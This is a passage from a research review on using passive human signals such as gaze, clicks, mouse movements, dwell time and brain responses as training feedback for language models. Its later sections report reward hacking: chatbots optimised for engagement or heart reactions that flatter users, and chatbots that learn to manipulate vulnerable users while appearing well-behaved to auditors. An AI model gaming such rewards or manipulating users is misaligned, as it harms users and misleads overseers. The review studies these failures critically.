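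In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model using eye-tracking data. Their dataset, GREAT, contains the eye movements of 38 students reading pairs of chatbot answers. Each student read 15 pairs drawn from a pool of 39 texts, then rated their preference on a five-point scale. Since the gaze and the preference came from the same person, gaze could in principle reveal something about that preference that the text doesn't.

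The text-only reward model combined a language model's representation of each answer with a measure of how predictable the answer's words were. On pairs where the student had a strong preference, it picked the preferred answer 60.1% of the time. Adding time per pixel of text and total fixation time raised this to 63.9%. When the researchers trained on all the pairs, including weak preferences and ties, the best overall accuracy was 50.5% without gaze and 51.7% with it.

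Strong preferences made up about 30% of the 487 usable readings, or roughly 146, so a gain of 3.8 percentage points on them means five or six more correct predictions. He and colleagues tried four combinations of gaze measures, and two had p-values just under 0.05. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests.

The text-only model was also weak. The students' ratings matched existing public labels for the same pairs about 80% of the time, so a model that predicted only which answer people generally prefer should have done far better than 60%. Gaze may just have supplied information about the texts that the reward model missed.

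The direction of the effects is also puzzling. In separate regression models, answers with more time per pixel and more backward eye movements were labelled higher quality, but answers with more total fixation time were labelled lower quality. He and colleagues had predicted that *less* time per pixel would go with higher quality, yet they count the opposite result as support for their hypothesis. Such flexible interpretation makes it hard to say what a developer should expect from new texts.

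A reward model that needs recorded gaze as an input can't score the new answers the language model writes during RLHF, because nobody has read them. Recorded gaze is therefore more useful if developers need it only to train the reward model.

### Using gaze in direct preference optimization

Gaze can be used to train the language model itself. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data to help build a dataset of preferred and rejected texts, then used DPO to train a language model to write with a particular sentiment. They concluded that gaze can be a valuable signal for tuning. Sentiment is a much narrower target than answer quality, though.

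Bondar and colleagues kept the ordinary pairs and used gaze to change the loss. Their task was to recognise grammatical sentences. They took 153 sentences, each in a grammatical and an ungrammatical version, and used recordings from 38 people who had each read one version of every sentence. To the DPO loss they added a multiple of

$$\cos(h_A, h_B) \times \lVert g_A - g_B \rVert$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the language model's internal representations of the two versions, and their cosine is close to 1 when they are similar. The second factor is the distance between the readers' gaze measures for the two versions. If the cosine is 0.9, a gaze distance of 3 adds 2.7 and a distance of 0.5 adds 0.45, so training pushes the two representations apart most strongly when people read the versions very differently.

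The table shows results for Mistral 7B on new sentences, without gaze data at test time. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training | Sentences similar to the training data | Less similar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO, text only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO with the cosine but no gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
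| DPO with individual readers' gaze | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| DPO with gaze averaged over readers | 0.490 | 0.455 |

The third row is a useful control because it shows the effect of pushing the representations apart without eye-tracking. On the less similar sentences, this alone produced nearly half of the improvement over text-only DPO. The rest appeared only when the researchers added gaze.

That remainder could still have another cause. Nobody read both versions of a sentence, so each gaze distance compares two different people and partly reflects how fast each of them reads. When gaze was averaged over readers, the score on the less similar sentences fell to 0.455, almost the same as with no gaze, even though averaging removes much of this personal variation and should make the effect of the grammatical error clearer. Accuracy was still higher than without gaze, at 78% compared with 74%. Averaging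 may discard something useful about individual readers, or the model may have benefited from random variation in the strength of the extra term, since each sentence had 20 different pairs of readers.

Bondar and colleagues also added synthetic gaze for 30 more sentence pairs. Adding it barely changed the method's scores, which went from 0.472 to 0.471 on similar sentences and from 0.436 to 0.446 on the others. The predictor they used couldn't estimate how long each fixation lasts, so this was a limited test.

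### Which gains survive fair controls?

So far, no gain from eye-tracking in predicting preferences between chatbot answers has held up under all three controls: a test with shuffled gaze, a comparison with an equally large model, and a test on new readers and texts. In most cases nobody has run these controls, so the gains may still be real.

Model size complicates the comparison for GazeReward, even though the trainable network that processes gaze has only about half a million parameters, compared with the reward model's 8 billion. Placing gaze in front of the text also gives the reward model an extra input for every token, and the gaze predictor adds 17.5 or 125 million parameters trained on other data. A fair comparison would keep the same structure but replace the predicted reading times with shuffled ones, or with the number of letters in each word. Word length can be counted directly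 from the text, and in OASST-ETC its average correlation with total reading time was 0.43. If word length worked as well as synthetic gaze, the gaze predictor would be unnecessary.

The extension by Lee and colleagues adds only two parameters to the original GazeReward, so model size doesn't confound the comparison between them, but it still lacks a comparison with text alone. Bondar and colleagues come closest to a full set of controls, with an ablation that removes gaze and a test on new sentences without human readers. But they didn't shuffle the gaze distances between sentence pairs, and their task concerns grammar, which has a right answer that preferences usually lack.

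Shuffling gaze recordings between texts isn't a sufficient control, because it destroys information about the text as well as about the reader. A better control would swap the recordings of two people who read the same pair of answers. If the reward model then predicted each person's choice less accurately, gaze would contain information about the individual, whereas unchanged accuracy would mean the model was getting information only about the text from gaze.

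GREAT and OASST-ETC already contain the data for this test, with about 17 readers per text in GREAT and up to three per pair in OASST-ETC. He et al. tested their model on held-out data, but they don't report holding out all the data from any reader or text. There were only 39 texts, so the test pairs probably included many answers that were also in the training data. Splitting the data by both reader and text would leave very few training examples, so a convincing result would probably need more recordings.

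## What do mouse movements, clicks, faces and brain signals add?

Clicks, mouse movements and bodily reactions can help a system guess what a person preferred without asking them, but they are much weaker evidence of how strong the preference was. Researchers understand clicks on search results best, because search engines have learned from them for more than twenty years.

### How search engines learned to interpret clicks

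Someone who searches for how long cooked rice keeps may click the first result because it looks best to them or because it comes first. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, used eye-tracking to separate these explanations and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased".

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations in Web Search*, the extended version by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), describes students answering ten questions using Google. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether the first result was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and asked judges which description looked more relevant. When the judges favoured the result now in first place, students clicked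 only that result in 15 cases and only the second in one. When the judges favoured the result now in second place, students still clicked only the first in 10 cases and only the second in 7.

Clicks also depended on the other results available. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant on average. A click therefore shows only that a result seemed worth opening given the alternatives, not that it was good.

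The correction is to compare each clicked result with the results that the person saw and skipped. Suppose someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5 in a list of seven. People mostly read such lists from top to bottom, so this person probably saw results 2 and 4 and skipped them. The rule treats a clicked result as preferred to every unclicked result above it, which gives 3 over 2, 5 over 2, and 5 over 4. The click on result 1 gives no preference, because no result is above it. The rule removes most of the position bias by using only the clicks that went against the order on the screen.

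These preferences matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Reversing the list did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. The rule's weak point is its assumption that people saw the results they skipped. Students had looked at the second result in 83% of cases before clicking the third, but had looked at the first in only 55% of cases before clicking the fifth.

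Joachims and colleagues also tried a rule in which a clicked result beats the unclicked one just *below* it. This rule mostly repeats the search engine's own ranking. Its accuracy was higher still, at 84.1%, but clicking the first result every time would score 62.4% under the same rule, and its accuracy was only 70% when the list was reversed.

Rewording a search was also informative. Sometimes a student clicked nothing, reworded the search and then clicked a result. Judges who read the actual pages preferred that result to the top result of the earlier search 85% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

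Developers can use the same correction for lists of suggestions, but they need other signals for ordinary conversations, because a chatbot usually shows one answer and the user has nothing to skip.

### Time spent on a page

Dwell time is how long a person stays on a page after opening it. A common rule in search research treats more than 30 seconds as a sign of satisfaction, but dwell time also depends on the page's length. Someone who reads 240 words a minute finishes a 100-word page in 25 seconds, so the rule doesn't count them as satisfied even if the page answered their question perfectly. On a 2,000-word page, the same reader reaches 30 seconds after only 120 words, perhaps before finding anything useful. Dividing dwell time by page length doesn't fully solve this, because someone who finds the answer in the first line of a long page and leaves will have a very low time per word.

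The older evidence is mixed. According to the review by Joachims and colleagues, reading time indicated interest in news stories, but a 2004 study by Kelly and Belkin found that it didn't indicate relevance in searches, because it varied so much between people and tasks.

AI summaries above the search results make dwell time even harder to interpret. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that a user may spend a long time on a page because the summary failed to answer the question. Long dwell time would then be a good sign for the page but a bad one for the summary. It could also be a good sign for both, if the summary made the user curious.

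One study compared several methods on 6,589 searches in which users rated the summary from 1 to 5. A fixed rule based on dwell time had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, and one based on clicks and rewording had 0.18. The study's own method, a language model trained to interpret each action in light of the question and the pages opened, reached 0.46.

Part of that 0.46 comes from the text of the summary rather than from behaviour. When Wang and colleagues removed the behavioural data from the input of a model they hadn't trained for the task, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.35. In a laboratory study with 31 people, it fell from 0.41 to 0.29. Behaviour therefore contains some information that the text lacks, but only a moderate amount. The ratings in the larger dataset come only from people who answered a pop-up questionnaire, and these people may not be typical.

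### Mouse and webcam data on chatbot answers

Chang and colleagues built the closest equivalent of click data for chatbots. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 online workers and 1,336 question-and-answer tasks. Each worker chose a Wikipedia topic and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. In 695 tasks, workers saw answers from two language models side by side and said which they preferred. In the other 641, they saw one answer at a time. Ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

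Mouse position closely matched gaze position when answers were long, because workers had to keep the pointer over the text to scroll. The two were only weakly related when answers were short.

The researchers turned these recordings into features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far into it they read. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many small decision trees, to predict which answer the worker preferred.

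| Model | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text only | 55.5% |
| Language model | Text and 50 selected features | 59.0% |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features | 64.2% |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9% |

The text-only result is close to chance, probably because all the chatbots gave good answers and the workers knew little about the topics. Removing mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing gaze data, but with 695 comparisons each accuracy has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so this difference could be due to chance. When Chang and colleagues trained separate forests by answer length, the forest for short answers relied much more on gaze. This fits the explanation that mouse data become useful when people have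 to scroll.

The reported rise from 55% to 64% is probably too large. The researchers tested the forest by cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had served as the test. But they had already picked the 50 best features using all the data. With more than 100 features to choose from, some will match the workers' votes by chance, and the selection favours features that do so in the test data too. The forest with all the features avoids this problem, so its 60.7% is the safer figure. It cuts the gain over text from about nine points to five.

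Mouse movements may also have revealed the vote itself, because workers entered their preference below the answers while the recording continued. Someone who had decided on the left answer might move the pointer across it on the way to the rating control, or look at it again while voting. For some features, the researchers excluded the periods when they estimated that workers were voting or typing. Other features, such as the total number of recorded points on each answer, still include those periods. Putting the rating control on a separate page would remove the problem.

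The researchers also don't report whether they kept all of a worker's tasks in the same fifth of the data. Since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, the forest may have learned some of their habits and could do worse with new users.

Predicting how highly someone rates a single answer is a harder and more realistic test. Mouse, gaze and length together explained only about 5% of the variation in the workers' scores from 1 to 5, partly because some workers gave higher scores than others and few varied their scores much within a session.

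### Does mouse data improve the trained chatbot?

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. GPT-4.1 mini, a larger model, scored the small models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Average rise in score |
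|---|---|
| Workers' own votes | 0.11 |
| Text-only language model | 0.12 |
| Forest with gaze but no mouse | 0.11 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Forest with mouse but no gaze | 0.35 |

The claim that implicit signals nearly tripled the improvement is based on comparing 0.35 with 0.12. The 0.35 comes from the forest without gaze. The forest with both signals, which reached 64% accuracy, improved the scores by only 0.19.

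Oddly, the mouse-based predictions worked three times as well as the votes that the forest was trained to predict. One reason may be that votes come without a measure of confidence, so the researchers had to use ordinary DPO for them. The forest may also have smoothed out careless votes. But neither explanation accounts for the large gap between the two forests that used mouse data. The researchers suspect that the forest that also used gaze picked up noise from the webcam.

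Chance could also be part of the explanation. Mouse-based training beat text-based training for six of the eight language models. If each model counts as one observation, the average advantage is 0.23 with a standard error of about 0.12, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In a small check with human judges, though, the forest with both signals improved one model's answers to 30 questions.

Like a reward model that needs recorded gaze, the forest can label past conversations for DPO but can't score fresh answers during RLHF.

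### What users do after an answer

People copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its jokes, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the jokes they like. They would then copy 40% of all factual answers and 4% of all jokes, and a system that treats copying as approval would wrongly rate the jokes far below the factual answers. The same 4% would result if users liked only 8% of the jokes and copied half of those.

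*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tries to separate satisfaction from the tendency to copy by training one model to predict satisfaction and another to predict whether a satisfied user would copy that kind of answer. It proves that the method is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, but these are hard to estimate. The experiments used datasets of ordinary ratings to simulate copying, so they don't show how well real copying predicts satisfaction. Edits could be more informative than copies because they show what the user wanted changed, though a user may also edit a good answer just to fit it into a document.

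Users rephrase requests more often than they give any form of praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 31% were new attempts at an earlier request, most with some feedback on what to change, and only 1.25% were positive feedback. But the share of new attempts depends heavily on how they are defined. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, counted only 2.9% of user messages as new attempts and put 57% in a category for building on the previous task. The WildChat scheme has no such category, so a request like "now add a section on chicken" might count as a new attempt. The two studies also had different groups of users.

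A better check is whether a user's next message predicts the user's own judgement of the last answer. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. The best detector that saw only the user's message had an average precision of 33%, so roughly one in three of its alarms was correct, compared with about one in six for random guessing. The same detector reached 32% when it saw only the chatbot's answer, so the user's reaction added little. For GPT-5.1 without further training, reading the message instead of the answer raised precision from about 20% to 26%.

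Some complaints make sense only in context. One user asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop, got one, and replied "SHORTER". Adding the user's previous message raised the precision of one method, which looks for unusual messages, from 20% to 33%.

Many users never voice their dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues asked 1,058 people to note their private reactions while they chatted. One inexperienced traveller found a packing checklist generic and thought it didn't account for the conference they were attending, but their next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation.

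Leaving is even harder to interpret. In the coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied, about a third of conversations ended after a single message. Some of those developers had what they needed and others had given up, but their logs look the same. *TRACE* (2026), a system for finding dissatisfied users, handles this by giving correcting the chatbot a weight of 1.0, repeating a request 0.8 and giving up 0.5. It investigates a conversation when a signal's weight times the detector's confidence reaches 0.7, so giving up can never trigger an investigation by itself. That seems sensible, but the designers fixed the weights in advance rather than estimating them from users' ratings.

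Training on these reactions has had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model learns more from knowing what the user objected to than from knowing only that they objected. The extra information helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Faces and brain signals

The EMPATHIC framework, published in 2020, was an early attempt to learn from people's reactions, such as a wince just before a robot drops a cup. Researchers filmed the faces of people watching a program make good and bad moves, and trained a neural network to infer from their reactions how well the program was doing. The network could rank events in the task from best to worst, and could also help judge a robot arm's movements in a different task.

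Brain signals could reveal a reaction that doesn't show on the face. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a decoder to estimate the probability $p$ that a short recording contains this response. A simulated robot arm learning to move a can past several obstacles received a reward of $1-p$ in addition to the task rewards.

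The decoder was barely better than chance for some people, but the arm often learned almost as well as it did from a detailed handwritten reward function. For example, if the decoder gives an average error probability of 0.55 after bad moves and 0.45 after good ones, the average reward is 0.45 for bad moves and 0.55 for good ones. A single reward gives little information about whether a move was good, but the difference adds up over thousands of moves.

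However, nobody watched this arm. Kim replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a different robot make mistakes, so something other than a viewer's judgment must have determined when to replay an error response. The experiment shows that an algorithm can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that brain signals reveal how much room people want a robot to leave around a cereal box. An error-related potential may also reflect surprise, so a viewer could show one when the robot does something unexpected but better than what they had in mind.

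### Which action caused the reaction?

Reactions lag behind the events that cause them. If a robot makes 20 small movements a second and a person frowns half a second after a mistake, the robot has made ten more movements by then, and a simple system would attribute the frown to the last one.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies a related delay, in people who supervise a robot and take over when it goes wrong. For example, if the supervisor of a self-driving car grabs the wheel just before it hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road. In a simulation of a walking figure, a standard method earned an average reward of 4,165 when a supervising program stepped in promptly and 3,343 when it stepped in late, with the same amount of data.

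Their solution is to ask supervisors how late they took over, on a four-level scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed". If a supervisor took over during a stretch of driving, that stretch must be worse than one that an equally strict or stricter supervisor let pass. These comparisons are used to train a cost function through the Bradley–Terry model, which helps to identify which earlier actions were bad. On a simulated highway with human supervisors, 34% of drives with this method ended in a crash or similar failure, compared with 85% for the standard method. The figure was 58% when the researchers used rough guesses about the delay instead of the supervisors' answers.

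Taking over is a deliberate act, so these results don't show how long a frown or a brain response takes. But they do show that the length of a delay is ambiguous, as with slow answers to a comparison. A late takeover could mean that the supervisor was distracted or trusted the robot to recover. Zhu and colleagues resolve this by asking the supervisor, which works but takes effort, and the main advantage of passive signals is that people produce them without effort.

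### Comparing the signals

The table compares what each signal requires and how well it has worked. The measures of success differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the signals.

| Signal | Equipment | What it most directly indicates | Best available result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking past a higher search result | Server logs | The clicked result looked better than the skipped one | Agrees with judges 81% of the time (chance: 50%) |
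| Dwell time in searches with an AI summary | Server logs | Interest, or a need the summary didn't meet | Correlation of 0.29 with ratings |
| Mouse and webcam gaze | Browser and calibrated webcam | Which answer the person read more of | Predicts 61–64% of choices (chance: 50%) |
| Next message to a chatbot | Chat logs | Something the last answer lacked | Average precision of 33% (chance: 18%) |
| Facial reaction | Camera | Approval or dismay at a recent event | Ranks events in a simple task |
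| Error-related potential | Electrode cap | The person noticed something wrong or unexpected | Trains a simulated arm from replayed recordings |

Most of these results concern which option a person preferred or whether they were satisfied. A developer who has already recorded the person's vote needs to know whether mouse movements distinguish a firm vote from a hesitant one, as switching between two images helped indicate confidence. IFLLM may already contain some of the data to test this, because workers also scored the quality of answers. If workers who scored the two answers very differently also moved the mouse differently from those who scored them similarly, developers could learn something about preference strength from mouse data with almost no extra effort.

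## What goes wrong when passive signals are collected and optimised at scale?

A signal that measures preference well can still be a bad thing to reward. If people tend to look longer at images they like, a developer can use gaze time to estimate which of two existing images someone prefers. But if the developer trains a system to increase gaze time, it will learn to produce whatever people keep looking at, whether they like it or not. Engineers call it reward hacking when the reward rises without the thing it was meant to measure. Collecting signals at scale also causes other problems, because people behave differently once they know a system is analysing their behaviour, and because the recordings reveal far more than preferences.

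### How a reward for gaze time goes wrong

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for the time users spend looking at its answers about cooked rice. The table gives invented figures for four possible answers.

| Answer | Length | Gaze time | Gaze time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 40 words | 10 s | 0.25 s |
| Correct, but after a long history of rice | 400 words | 100 s | 0.25 s |
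| Correct, but so convoluted that the user reads it twice | 40 words | 20 s | 0.50 s |
| A false warning that rice turns deadly within an hour, which the alarmed user rereads | 40 words | 25 s | 0.63 s |

Training on total gaze time favours the history of rice. Dividing gaze time by answer length removes that incentive, but then the false warning scores highest and the clear answer ties for last. This worry is realistic because readers in the OASST-ETC experiment spent longer per word on the answers annotators had rejected.

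The developer may not be able to foresee this from the original data. If all the recorded answers were short and clear, gaze time might have matched users' interest quite well. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike any in the data, for which the correlation may not hold.

### Users who consume more than they want to

Even a platform designed only to make its users happy can make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

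In their model, a user scrolling through posts has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's preferences count as the user's real ones. After each post, the impulsive side carries on automatically with probability $p$, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of $v$ from each post until it has had enough, which happens with probability $1-q$ after each one. Every post also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The averages are then

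$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value to the user} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula comes from the posts the user wanted to see. The second comes from the extra scrolling, which only wastes time. If the net value is negative, the user's thoughtful side keeps them away altogether.

Suppose $W$ is 1, $v$ is 1.5 and $q$ is 0.9, so the user wants to see ten posts on average. The formulas give these results as the platform makes its content more moreish:

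| Moreishness $p$ | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts the user to keep consuming) changes, the longest sessions are always worth nothing to the user.

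Better content can lengthen sessions too. If $p$ is 0 and the user wants to see 14 posts instead of 10, the session is also 14 posts long, but its net value is 7 instead of 1. Session length can't distinguish these cases. Return visits are slightly more informative, because the thoughtful side decides whether to come back, but this user would return in both cases.

Making content more moreish can help users up to a point. Suppose raising $p$ also makes each post more valuable, so that $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. The user then does best at $p = 0.5$, with sessions of 11 posts. A platform that maximised session length would go on to about 19 posts, where the net value is back to zero. The model shows how engagement optimisation could help users before more of it harms them, but not how often this happens.

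### What engagement ranking promotes on social media

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

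The table shows the effect of the ranking algorithm compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
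| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that this algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, then, engagement rose while satisfaction fell. But users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so engagement was still a guide to what they wanted, though a weak one.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated most highly. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, mostly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A version that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely avoided the problem. Each simulated feed came from a pool of only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm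 had selected, so a platform with millions of tweets might get different results.

Some kinds of engagement are better evidence of people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. The users' stated values, such as caring or tradition, correlated positively with the values expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30 on average) but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well (0.22 to 0.41), but replies hardly matched them (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans).

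A likely reason is that people often reply to posts they disagree with. X has reportedly weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring the user more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement include only 961 actions by 149 people.

### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

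Unlike a ranking algorithm, which can only choose among posts that people have written, a chatbot can write whatever raises the signal. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded chatbots for long conversations or for signs of laughter, such as "lol", in the user's reply. The chatbots trained on laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) optimised for conversation length on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters. They trained a reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the number of users who came back by more than 30%.

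The return visits suggest that many users found some value in the change, but people can have other reasons to keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) considers curiosity, guilt and anger as well as enjoyment. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, and people who are falling for a chatbot would probably talk to it more anyway. Even so, rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations could train it to express romantic interest.

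In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues optimised a chatbot to different degrees for heart reactions from users. A heart is a deliberate act, so it is closer to explicit feedback than gaze time is, but they used it in the same way, as a by-product of ordinary conversations. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

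| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version that put the most weight on hearts said it repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The gain was small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

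Before this training, the reward model was tested on ten earlier chatbots, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts that users gave. Nobody had optimised those chatbots for hearts, so the test couldn't show how a chatbot would behave once it was trained to get them.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update after three days. It hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

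### Who gets the flattery?

Chatbots trained on users' reactions can learn to treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

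A chatbot that can't tell what each user wants may change its behaviour towards everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share who wanted this from 0% to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 real posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum readers had judged half of these posters to be in the wrong.

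The model cleared at-fault posters about 3 to 4 percentage points more often for every ten points added to the share of validation-seeking users. Without such users, training left this rate almost unchanged. The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with either group. Asking for honesty didn't help much. Among models trained with 25% or 50% validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who made no request.

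When the researchers let the model see what each user wanted during training, it mostly learned to favour those who wanted validation. It cleared at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. This agrees with Williams and Carroll's findings. Both experiments used simulated users, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real people. However, five of six usable chatbots that other teams had trained for empathy also cleared at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than the models they were built from did.

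### Can explicit judgments keep optimisation in check?

Developers can combine a passive signal with explicit judgments, as Han and colleagues did. When they put a lower weight on hearts, helpfulness still fell, but only a quarter as much as with the higher weight. The gain in hearts was about a third as large, and they saw no repeated goodbyes. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

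The explicit judgment also has to be independent of the signal it is meant to check. Zhang and colleagues replaced the users' emotional reactions with ratings from another AI model that did not know what the users privately wanted. For posters who asked for honesty, raising the share of validation-seekers from none to 50% still had an effect of 13 points, down from 17. The rating model had read the whole conversation, including the user's pleased or annoyed replies, so it probably picked up the same bias.

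Developers can instead use passive signals only to decide how much each comparison counts, as ResponseRank does with response times. The annotator's choice still determines which answer is better. The chatbot can't raise its reward by making readers hurry or hesitate, because the developer recorded the times before training. This should rule out the crudest kinds of reward hacking, but mistakes in the weights can still affect the reward model. For example, if annotators decide faster about short answers, the reward model may learn to exaggerate differences between them. The MultiPref experiment can't show how serious this is, because it tested the reward models on benchmarks without training a chatbot against them.

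Developers can also audit the trained system. OpenAI tested its update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the chatbot's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were good. Its standard evaluations didn't measure flattery. Zhang and colleagues found that even existing benchmarks for flattery did not detect the change in their models, while posts with a known verdict did. An audit therefore needs cases where the pleasing answer differs from the right one.

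In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted continued use. A ten-point rise in the share of answers that got a heart on someone's first day went with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. But continued use is a form of engagement, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Asking users a few weeks later whether the advice had helped would be a better check.

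### How people behave when they know a system is watching

So far we have assumed that people react naturally and only the system adapts. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users adapt too. In the experiment, 750 people were asked to listen to songs on a custom music player, and half were told that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Participants also received different descriptions of how the algorithm learned their taste, although the way it chose songs stayed the same.

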